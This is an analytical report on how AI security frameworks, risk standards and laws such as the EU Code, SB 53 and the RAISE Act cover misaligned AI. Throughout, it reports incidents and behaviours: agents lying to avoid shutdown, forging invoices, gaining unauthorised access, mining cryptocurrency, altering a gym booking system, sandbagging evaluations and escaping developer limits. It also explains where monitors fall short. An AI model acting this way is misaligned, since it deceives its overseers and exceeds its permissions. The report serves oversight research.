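The agencies discuss deceptive behaviour separately, and write that some AI systems have shown a capacity for "strategic deception", which includes giving false information and hiding abilities or intentions. An agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, or conceal a security flaw it has found. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, or when they respond as though they are.

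The agencies do not use the term "power-seeking", but they define "privilege compromise" as an agent gaining "more access rights than necessary for its function", which is close to the definition of power-seeking. The causes they list are human errors, such as misconfiguration and overly broad permissions, and they do not suggest that an agent might seek extra access on its own. The shutdown example is closer to power-seeking, since an agent that lies to avoid a shutdown is also trying to stop people from correcting it.

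One of the agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), has since cited a case with no attacker as an example of goal misalignment and specification gaming. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user had wanted a place in a class but had not approved the method. To the gym, this would have looked much like an intrusion. The agency also advised online services to prepare for agents that find and exploit weaknesses.

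The rest of the guidance is often about attackers. Three of its five worked scenarios depend on a malicious person, including the only scenario in the section on behaviour, in which an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up" the firewall logs. The entry on rogue agents covers agents that an attacker has compromised, for example through stolen credentials or tampered components. The agencies also tell organisations to prepare procedures for responding to "agent compromise", but they don't recommend equivalent procedures for agents that go wrong without being compromised. In October 2026, US agencies called such cases "control incidents", meaning significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits or oversight.

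### Which of the agencies' measures would detect misalignment?

The guidance contains more than 100 recommendations. Only a few are designed to reveal a misaligned agent, but some of those are specific enough to use.

| Measure | What it does | Value against a misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Flag differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour | Detects | Catches an agent that announces one plan and follows another |
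| Use independent monitors to check agents' reports against system logs | Detects | Would probably have exposed the forged invoices in the *Tmax* case |
| Log and audit changes in identity and privileges | Detects | Reveals access that an agent has gained for itself |
| Compare an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline | Detects | Catches a changed objective if the agent states it |
| Keep agents from writing to logs | Protects evidence | Stops an agent from removing the record of what it did |
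| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Limits damage | Can stop a harmful action if the reviewer recognises it |
| Make agents prove that they are running unmodified code | Detects tampering | None, because a misaligned agent can pass |

The second measure is almost exactly what level 3 requires for deceptive behaviour. The rule about logs makes this comparison more reliable. The agencies add that a person should review any request to delete logs.

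The measures on privileges also cover power-seeking. The agencies recommend that organisations limit each agent to the minimum access its task requires, forbid it to change its own privileges, and record any change to them. They also recommend regular tests of whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including monitors and human approval. These measures work regardless of why an agent gained access, so it matters little that the agencies attribute excess access to human error.

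Checking for "goal drift" can miss goals that a model learned in training. The agencies want operators to compare an agent's active objectives with an approved specification before it acts. This can work for an agent that writes down its objectives and then changes them, but a learned goal may never appear in writing. The CoinRun agent had no written objective to compare, and a language model with a similar fault could restate its instructions correctly and still pursue something else.

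The advice on testing comes closer to covering goal misgeneralisation. The agencies recommend evaluations that include "edge cases beyond typical training conditions", and others that vary the tools available, the timing and the presence of other agents. A tester who followed this advice with CoinRun might have moved the coin and seen the agent miss it. But the agencies tell testers to look at performance and risk, not at which goal the agent is following. A tester who recorded only the lower score could wrongly conclude that the agent had lost some skill.

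The agencies say that small changes in wording can alter the results of current evaluations, which also capture only part of the conditions in real use. They say these weaknesses make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They therefore advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. This advice is sensible while tests are poor, but it may lead an organisation short of time to adopt the measures that limit damage and leave out the few that would explain what went wrong.

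### Safety and security in Cisco's framework

Cisco's framework starts each entry from what an attacker wants, as ATLAS does, although it was written to combine AI security with AI safety and so ought to be the most complete of the three. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* defines AI safety partly as keeping systems "in alignment with human values". Its taxonomy divides risks into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, but it defines the objectives as the goals or motives behind adversarial activity.

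This affects even the entries that sound like misalignment. "Rogue Agent Introduction" is listed under agent injection, as a way to compromise communications. "Goal Manipulation" is listed under goal hijacking, and Cisco's researchers, relating that objective to cybercrime law, describe an attacker who "coerces misalignment of a model". An analyst working on the ROME case could find an entry for unauthorised network access, but it is listed under supply chain compromise, so the analyst would probably start looking for a tampered component.

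The safety half lists 25 categories of harmful content, which Cisco notes can arise without an attack. But these categories describe what a model produces, such as hate speech, malware or unauthorised medical advice. One of them, "Scams and Deception", is grouped with harms to individuals and groups. An agent that lies to its operator about a deleted database has not produced harmful content in the usual sense, and a scam filter would not be designed to catch the lie.

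Cisco also compares its framework with ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy, the OWASP lists and industry guidelines on seven dimensions, including content safety, multi-agent systems and supply chains. Cisco gives its own framework a "yes" on all seven. Misalignment is not one of the seven, so the comparison cannot show whether any of the frameworks covers it.

Cisco's measures are less developed than its taxonomy. It proposes profiles of how agents should behave and use tools, and separate areas that confine their actions. These would mostly limit damage, although a behaviour profile could also help reveal an agent that departs from it. Cisco left most of the detailed controls for later releases and planned a separate taxonomy for agents.

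These documents use the word "rogue" to mean different things. OWASP uses it for misaligned and compromised agents, the six agencies for compromised ones, and Cisco for an agent that an attacker introduces. Google's Secure AI Framework has a risk called "rogue actions", a name that doesn't specify the cause. Cisco's summary of Google's framework mentions data poisoning, prompt injection, theft or tampering with models, and insecure output, but not rogue actions. The documents have to be compared by their definitions, because matching the titles would pair OWASP's misaligned agents with the agencies' compromised ones.

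### Coverage levels

| Document | Deceptive behaviour | Power-seeking | Goal misgeneralisation | Detection or damage limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026 edition) | 2 | 3 | 1 | Both, but no specific check for deception |
| Six agencies' guidance (May 2026) | 3 | 3 | 1 | Both, with specific checks for deception and excess access |
| Cisco framework (December 2025) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Mostly damage limitation |

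OWASP barely earns its 3 for power-seeking. Its examples include agents that take over workflows and copy themselves, and watching for unexpected tool use and new communication partners, as it advises, would catch some of that behaviour. OWASP would also earn a 3 for deceptive behaviour if it advised developers to compare an agent's reports with its logs. Cisco's scores are based on its general statements that AI systems should stay aligned with human values and that people should be able to audit and control what agents do.

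None of the documents names goal misgeneralisation or includes a specific test for it. The scores of 1 reflect broad phrases such as "goal misalignment" and "intended function". These could include a goal that a system learned by accident, but they would lead few readers to look for one.

No document reaches level 4 either. The six agencies present their measures as recommended practice, and an organisation can follow most of them without checking an agent's reports against its logs. The regular outside reviews they suggest concern "privileged architectures", the parts of a system with high levels of access. A reviewer could approve the access controls without seeing evidence of whether the agent reports truthfully to its operators.

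## Do general AI risk management standards address misalignment?

The best-known AI risk management standards, from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), contain steps that could deal with misalignment but barely mention it. Unlike a threat catalogue, a risk management standard sets out a process for finding, assessing and treating risks, and mostly leaves each organisation to identify its own risks. NIST cut one of its few explicit references to misalignment before publication.

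Suppose a shop uses an agent to issue refunds. OWASP's agent list has an entry on rogue agents, which would prompt the staff to ask whether theirs could become one. Under a management standard, they would instead list the risks themselves, rate each by likelihood and severity, give it an owner, choose a treatment and review the results regularly. If nobody lists the risk that the agent will report failed refunds as successful, the staff can carry out every later step properly without dealing with it.

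### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size in any sector. Its four functions are Govern, which covers policies and responsibilities; Map, which identifies risks in context; Measure, which assesses them; and Manage, which covers decisions about what to do about them. NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories that describe outcomes rather than prescribe methods, as Dhiman points out in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

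This design does not require an attacker. NIST warns that changes in training data can affect a system in ways that are hard to understand, and that AI systems' complexity makes failures hard to detect. Several of the framework's subcategories could apply to a misaligned system. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), by Barrett, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduces their wording and builds its own guidance on NIST's framework.

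| Subcategory | What NIST asks for | How a misaligned system could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Map 5.1 | Document the likelihood and size of each identified impact, using sources such as past uses and public incident reports | Nobody has identified the impact |
| Measure 3.2 | Consider ways to track risks that are hard to assess with current techniques | Nobody has listed the risk |
| Manage 1.1 | Decide whether the system achieves its intended purpose and whether work on it should proceed | The system does well in tests that resemble its training |
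| Manage 2.3 | Respond to a previously unknown risk when someone identifies it | The system's reports hide the evidence |
| Manage 2.4 | Be able to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use | The results look right |

Manage 2.4 comes closest to a control on misalignment. An organisation that followed it would have a way to switch off the ROME agent, whatever had led the agent to mine cryptocurrency. But someone first has to notice that the results are wrong, and the forged invoices in the *Tmax* case looked like the result the users wanted. The CoinRun agent would have passed a check under Manage 1.1 if the testers had left the coin in its usual place.

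The framework's basic definitions don't prompt readers to consider misalignment. NIST describes an AI system as one that generates outputs "for a given set of objectives", which suggests that the objectives are those people supplied. In CoinRun, however, the agent learned a different objective from the one the researchers supplied. In its executive summary, NIST uses the word "align" for people's decisions about AI, which should match their intended aims and values, but not for the system's behaviour.

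Barrett and colleagues quote NIST's recommendation that where an AI system presents catastrophic risks, development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage those risks sufficiently. An organisation worried about loss of control could cite this recommendation to justify a halt, but it would have to identify that risk itself.

### What the revision has changed

NIST is revising its AI Risk Management Framework but has not replaced the 2023 text. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The changes NIST names come from this plan, and none concerns misalignment. In April 2026, NIST also released a concept note for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*.

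The vocabulary has changed more visibly. NIST now calls AI "super intelligence" on its website, but its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified in September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name. NIST applies the new term to AI in general, so it does not indicate any new concern about very capable systems going wrong.

NIST addresses misalignment more directly in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), its guidance on control incidents, written with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It defines an "uninstructed" action as one that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take. But the guidance is separate from the risk management framework and builds on NIST's cybersecurity publications, so an organisation that uses only the framework may never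 see the definition.

### Twelve risks, and a definition that lost two phrases

In July 2024, NIST published a generative AI companion to the framework, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). The profile does name risks, twelve in all. By Dhiman's count, it also proposes more than 200 actions, which it links to the framework's four functions.

| Risks in the final profile | Main concern | Closest kind of harm |
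|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information or capabilities; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene, degrading or abusive content | Harmful material that a model can produce | Mostly misuse |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content, including deliberate disinformation | Misuse or mistake |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and attacks on AI systems | Misuse or attack |
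| Confabulation; harmful bias and homogenisation | False, biased or overly uniform output | Mostly mistakes |
| Data privacy; intellectual property; environmental impacts | Effects of building and using models | Varies |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models and software from third parties | Attack or mistake |
| Human-AI configuration | How people work with and relate to AI systems | Mistakes by people |

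Several of NIST's twelve risks can arise without an attacker, and learned bias counts as misalignment under Shah and colleagues' broad definition. But the list does not include deceptive behaviour, power-seeking or goal misgeneralisation. The human-AI configuration risk was the closest to these until NIST rewrote it.

The April 2024 draft defined that risk much more broadly. JD Supra's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* quotes the definition as including "misalignment or mis-specification of goals and/or desired outcomes" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems based on programming or anticipated human validation". The second phrase describes a system that tries to make its work look good to the person checking it, much like the coding system in DeepMind's example that learned to get its code accepted.

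NIST dropped both phrases from the final definition. The remaining text covers how people react to AI systems, whether by treating them as human, trusting them too much or too little, or becoming emotionally entangled with them. Over-reliance matters for misalignment because a person who trusts an agent too much is less likely to check its reports, but the definition now focuses on the person's error rather than the system's.

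There is a reasonable case for the edit. The draft put a machine's goals under a heading about arrangements between people and machines, where they did not belong. NIST also limited the final profile to risks that already had empirical evidence at the time, leaving out speculative risks of more advanced systems. But it did not give the two phrases their own heading, so the subject disappeared from the list. The evidence has improved since then, and the ROME and *Tmax* incidents and the power-seeking measured by Azarm and colleagues would be hard to call speculative.

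### NIST AI 800-1 and deliberate misuse

A third NIST document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, is about people who deliberately use powerful general models to harm public safety or national security. In it, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then NIST's unit for testing advanced AI, sets seven objectives for developers, including identifying potential misuse, protecting the model against unauthorised access and monitoring for misuse after release. The method depends on a human adversary throughout, since developers have to estimate malicious actors' goals, resources and obstacles. A footnote excludes accidental harms from the document's scope.

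The exclusion is odd because the document's definition of the models it covers lists evading human control as a dangerous ability. The definition comes from a 2023 executive order, which gives three examples of such abilities: making it easier to create weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The Institute added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, but none on evading control, so a developer worried that its model might deceive its overseers would find no guidance on what to do about it.

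For risks outside its scope, the Institute refers readers to other guidance, including the risk management framework and the Generative AI Profile. Neither names the three behaviours.

NIST has not finished the document. It published a second draft in January 2025 and took comments until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In March 2026, NIST still listed it among its current drafts. NIST also opened comments on another draft, on a related subject, in November, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" usually means the extra ability a model gives its user, so that subject also starts with a human user.

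### What an ISO certificate proves

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Unlike NIST's guidance, the standard offers certification. Accredited bodies issue the certificates, which typically last three years with an audit each year. ISO sells the text, but public descriptions explain how it works. It is a management system standard, with the same cycle of planning, doing, checking and improving as ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. Dhiman counts 38 controls under nine objectives. The standard requires a risk assessment, and an impact assessment for systems that could seriously affect people or society. An annex lists sources of AI risk, such as model drift and lack of explainability.

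The audit makes 42001 stricter than anything from NIST, because adopters must produce evidence that outsiders can examine. That evidence concerns the organisation's process, so it does not by itself put the standard at coverage level 4. Dhiman writes that the standard governs how an organisation runs its AI governance, and leaves context, contracts or the law to define which risks are high or unacceptable. An auditor of the shop that uses the refund agent could confirm that the staff had assessed their risks, chosen controls and kept records. The shop could still pass if the staff's list of risks covered biased refunds and leaked card details but not false reports.

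The annex of risk sources addresses misalignment only slightly. It lists lack of explainability, which makes a wrong goal harder to find, and drift, which can change an agent's behaviour after release. But neither describes a system that learned the wrong goal during training, and such a goal can remain stable without drifting.

ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance that adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, to AI. As with the other process standards, its users identify their own risks, so they can include misalignment or leave it out. It does not involve a certification audit.

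### Fuller coverage inside the same process

The Berkeley guidance shows how much a process standard can cover once someone specifies the risks. Barrett and colleagues keep NIST's four functions and subcategories and add advice under each one for developers of large general-purpose models. They also publish tables linking this advice to other standards and regulations.

The difference is clearest under Map 5.1, where NIST asks organisations to document the impacts they have identified. Barrett and colleagues turn this into a high-priority step: "Identify whether a GPAI/foundation model could lead to significant, severe, or catastrophic impacts". Their list of possible causes includes high-impact misuse, but also a model's ability to deceive or manipulate people harmfully, and the "loss of understanding and control" of a system in real use. A developer who follows the step has to consider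 all of these, even if its staff hadn't thought of them.

Either a fraudster or a misaligned system could use a capability to deceive, so this entry alone does not settle whether the guidance covers deceptive behaviour. The January 2025 version also expands on sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. This fits the definition of deceptive behaviour because it gives evaluators a false picture of what the model can do. Developers who trust the test will then base later decisions on a wrong estimate of the model's ability.

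Another high-priority step is to track important risks "even if they cannot yet be measured". One example is mis-specified objectives, when people express a goal badly, as with the agent that disabled security updates to maximise uptime. NIST's own subcategory on hard-to-measure risks allows for this, but Barrett and colleagues name a specific risk to track. The step would be more useful if the example also covered goals that people specify correctly but the system learns wrongly.

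Barrett and colleagues want developers to update the high-priority steps whenever they decide whether to proceed with a major stage of development or release. They present these steps as the minimum for anyone using the guidance, but the guidance is voluntary, and they are university researchers who cannot enforce it.

The 2025 version deferred coverage of agents. In February 2026, Berkeley published a separate profile for agentic AI, which also uses NIST's functions. It lists behaviours that closely match power-seeking: an agent gaining privileges or resources without authorisation, copying itself or resisting shutdown. Because current tests are limited, it advises organisations to treat sufficiently capable agents as untrusted, as Shah and colleagues also proposed.

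### China and Singapore

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is closer to a catalogue of risks than to a management standard. It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society. One listed risk is that future AI will acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power in competition with people. This is among the plainest descriptions of power-seeking in any government document, and the framework also makes preventing loss of control a general principle. But companies can easily put off acting on a warning about future systems, even though the ROME agent has already taken extra computing power during an ordinary training run.

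The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, is about the agents that companies are using now. It lists risks by outcome, such as erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. It advises organisations to limit each agent's tools and access, choose when a person must approve an action, test agents before release and monitor them afterwards. A company could apply all of this to a misaligned agent without knowing it was misaligned. ROME's mining, for instance, would count as an unauthorised action.

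Sorting risks by outcome works less well when the outcome looks acceptable. A forged invoice table counts as an erroneous action only once someone discovers the forgery. Singapore's advice would therefore do more to contain an agent than to explain its behavior. China's warning would complement it by identifying a cause of danger, though it gives companies less to do day to day.

### Can a process cover a risk that nobody names?

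Defenders of process standards can argue that these standards cover any risk their users identify, including misalignment and new risks that a fixed list would miss. NIST's framework appeared in January 2023, before companies used agents widely, yet its subcategory on switching systems off applies to agents as written. Hospitals and banks also face different dangers, and each knows its own better than a standards committee does. Berkeley's guidance supports this defence, because Barrett and colleagues fitted deception and loss of control into NIST's structure without altering it.

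The same guidance also supports the objection, because nobody would need to add these risks to it if users reliably found them on their own. Specialists in AI risk added them, and most users of a general standard lack that expertise.

There is a little evidence that people overlook risks missing from a list. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of accountability for language models and compares them with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and other instruments. Its classification of harms includes malicious use, misleading output and damage to society, but has no category for a system that pursues a goal of its own. Because the paper is about who should answer for harm and does not try to catalogue every cause, the omission proves little by itself. But it does show that careful researchers can work through these standards without being prompted to add misalignment.

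Chaturvedi and colleagues also found that the literature often calls for human oversight without specifying who reviews the system, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule it. This further weakens the defence, because a process can deal with an unexpected risk only if someone can notice it, and a reviewer can't do that if the only evidence is the agent's own report.

The defence holds better for some behaviours than for others. Power-seeking often leaves traces such as new connections, new keys or a larger bill for computing power. Some cases are now public, so an organisation that consults incident reports, as Map 5.1 suggests, has a fair chance of finding them. Deceptive behaviour is harder to identify because it can remove the signs that would lead an organisation to list it as a risk. Goal misgeneralisation is the least likely to be listed, since operators can mistake it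 for a loss of accuracy.

Process standards are therefore most useful to organisations that already know about misalignment. A developer with its own safety researchers can use NIST's framework to assign responsibility for deceptive behaviour and track it over time. A shop with an AI agent that handles refunds probably cannot, and is more likely to depend on the standard for ideas about what could go wrong. Dhiman, who favours combining NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act into one programme, concedes that all three are falling further behind agentic AI.

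The gap matters more as governments and buyers come to rely on voluntary standards. According to Dhiman, US agencies and buyers increasingly treat NIST's framework as an expected baseline. Colorado's original AI law, which the state replaced in 2026, went further by letting companies cite the framework or ISO/IEC 42001 in their legal defence. Such incentives encourage companies to follow a standard, but not to add risks that it doesn't mention.

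### Coverage levels

| Framework | Deceptive behaviour | Power-seeking | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NIST AI 600-1 (July 2024) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NIST AI 800-1 (second draft, January 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 (public descriptions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Berkeley profile for general-purpose AI (January 2025) | At least 2 | At least 1 | At least 1 |
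| Berkeley profile for agentic AI (February 2026) | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 1 |
| China's framework 2.0 (September 2025) | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 1 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI (January 2026) | At least 1 | At least 1 | At least 1 |

"At least" marks a minimum based only on the provisions described above. NIST's framework and the ISO standards score 1 because they include general duties to assess risks and deal with systems that depart from their intended use. AI 600-1 also scores 1 because NIST links the document's actions to the framework's functions. AI 600-1 would have scored 2 for deceptive behaviour if NIST had kept the April 2024 definition.

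AI 800-1 scores 0 even though its definition of a dangerous model mentions deception. The definition only determines which models the document covers, and every objective concerns misuse by people.

NIST could raise its framework's scores while keeping its process approach. Under Map 5.1, it could tell organisations to consider whether a system might misreport its work, acquire access it does not need or pursue a goal other than the intended one. With that addition, the framework would score 2 for all three behaviours. To score 3, it would need a specific check for each, such as comparing an agent's reports with independent logs.

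## What do laws and official codes require about loss of control?

The European Union, California and New York have placed duties on the developers of the most advanced models, and these duties come closer to covering misalignment than most security catalogues do. The EU's code of practice goes furthest. It names deception and power-seeking, and developers who sign it must assess the risk of losing control of a model before they release it, and must send the results to a regulator. But the duties apply to only a few companies, and a business that runs an agent on someone else's model has almost none of them.

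### The EU's duty on models with systemic risk

Most of the EU AI Act concerns AI systems for particular uses, such as hiring or credit scoring. A separate part covers general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced of these must assess and mitigate "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most capable models of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

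The Act does not specify how to do this work, so the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Providers that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others have to prove it by different means (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

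### Loss of control in the Code

Signatories must consider four risks for every model the chapter covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as the risk that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They say it may arise from misalignment with human intent or values, deception, resistance to goal modification, or power-seeking.

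This wording expressly includes misalignment as a cause, which the heading "loss of control" alone would not. The fixed list also avoids the main weakness of the NIST and ISO standards, which is that a provider can leave out loss of control by failing to think of it.

The Code also lists possible sources of risk, including a model's "propensities", or tendencies to behave in certain ways. Some of these are ordinary faults, such as hallucination, bias and unreliable performance, but others are much closer to misalignment.

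| Tendency listed in the Code | Closest behaviour |
|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent or values | Misalignment in general, which could include goal misgeneralisation |
| Using abilities in harmful ways, such as to manipulate or deceive | Deceptive behaviour |
| "Goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, or "power-seeking" | Power-seeking |
| "Colluding" with other models or systems | Deceptive behaviour or power-seeking, depending on what the systems do |
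| Lawlessness, or acting without reasonable regard to the law | Misalignment, if nobody told the model to break the law |

Samwald and colleagues define deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, and they include deliberate underperformance by a model that detects an evaluation. The word "systematically" makes this definition slightly narrower than the one used for the coverage levels. It would cover a model that regularly misreported its work, but might not cover a single forged table of invoices, as in the *Tmax* case.

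### What a provider has to do before release

The provider first writes scenarios of how people could lose control of the model. It then gathers outside evidence, such as incident records and research, and tests the model. The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Testers must also use techniques that minimise the risk of the model deceiving them, because a test result is of little use if the model was hiding what it could do.

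Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. They want testers to have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. Independent evaluators must also test the model unless it is no riskier than one the provider has already assessed, or the provider searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

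Next, the provider estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report must explain why the provider considers the risks acceptable and include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The samples let officials see what the model did as well as how it scored. The public gets at most a summary of the report.

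The Code's security measures also cover threats from the model itself. Its definition of "insider threats" includes AI models, and it tells providers to use sandboxes (closed computing environments) to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out of the company.

The weakest step is deciding what risk is acceptable. Providers set their own risk tiers, which they must define by a model's capabilities. Including its tendencies is optional. A provider could set its highest tier for loss of control at a model's ability to copy itself to an outside server. A model that couldn't do this but often lied to its overseers would stay below that tier. The provider would still have to justify its tiers to the AI Office, so the effectiveness of this step depends largely on how closely officials read the reports.

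### Who has signed, and what the EU can now enforce

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had not signed as of late July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce a risk, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission describes talks with providers as its "first tool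 of choice" and keeps the other powers for cases where talks are not enough.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments agreed in May 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Dhiman explains. The delay does not affect the Act's duties on models with systemic risk.

### SB 53 and the meaning of "catastrophic risk"

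California's law depends on two definitions. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

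- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- acts by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The second and third can happen without an attacker. The law excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from the model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage.

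The developer must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event. The two that concern control and deception most directly are "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" and a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine that developer's controls or monitoring. The other two are actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and unauthorised access to, or alteration or removal of, a model's weights that leads to death or injury.

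The deception clause is unusual because it doesn't require anyone to be harmed, but it has two limits. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so that developers can test for deception without reporting every positive result. The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Lying to the developer about a failed coding task would probably not qualify, but falsifying logs to hide an escape attempt might.

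SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. All of these developers must report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". These larger developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

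The law does not specify which tests a developer should run or what result would be too dangerous. Developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they do not have to use any. Large developers that break their own framework or fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

### New York's RAISE Act after the amendments

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. The amendments replaced a threshold based on computing costs with a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to the National Law Review.

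The amendments also moved the act closer to SB 53. The law firm Davis Polk notes that both laws require large developers to publish how they approach catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. New York will have a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final act sets lower fines than first proposed and does not require third-party audits or protect whistleblowers.

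The original definition of a reportable "safety incident" covered misalignment more clearly than California's does. According to Mondaq, it included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. This is close to what US agencies now call a control incident. A developer would not have had to show that the model had deceived anyone.

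### Which incidents developers must report

| Text | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
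| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Qualifying safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU Code's deadlines start when the provider learns that its model was involved in an incident, whether or not a person directed the model. Providers must also analyse the root cause, including the inputs and any failed safeguards, which should help to separate misuse from misalignment afterwards.

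California's reporting thresholds excluded the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models. At a state hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the news site Mission Local. The public learned of the attack from OpenAI and outside investigators.

This outcome is unsurprising because, although the models had escaped their developer's limits, SB 53 counts loss of control only when it causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk only at a very large scale. The EU Code's category for cybersecurity breaches has no such harm requirement. A system that requires reports only after injuries occur will miss many incidents that could help prevent them.

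### What an ordinary deployer must do

In the earlier example, a shop's refund agent might report failed refunds as successful. If the model behind the agent is advanced enough, these laws impose duties on the company that trained it, but they don't require the shop to test the agent for deception or report what happened. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the RAISE Act does not regulate deployers as a separate class. SB 53 also places its duties on developers. It lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, but the agent's false refund reports would fall far short of being one.

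In the EU, the shop would have some transparency duties. Since August 2026, deployers have had to label certain AI content and tell people when they use emotion recognition, as Soares explains. These rules reduce the chance that a customer mistakes a machine for a person, but they don't address whether the agent tells the shop the truth. The rules for high-risk systems would be more useful because they include logging and human oversight, but whether they apply depends on the system's intended purpose. From December 2027 they will cover an agent that assesses customers' credit, but they would not normally cover a refund agent.

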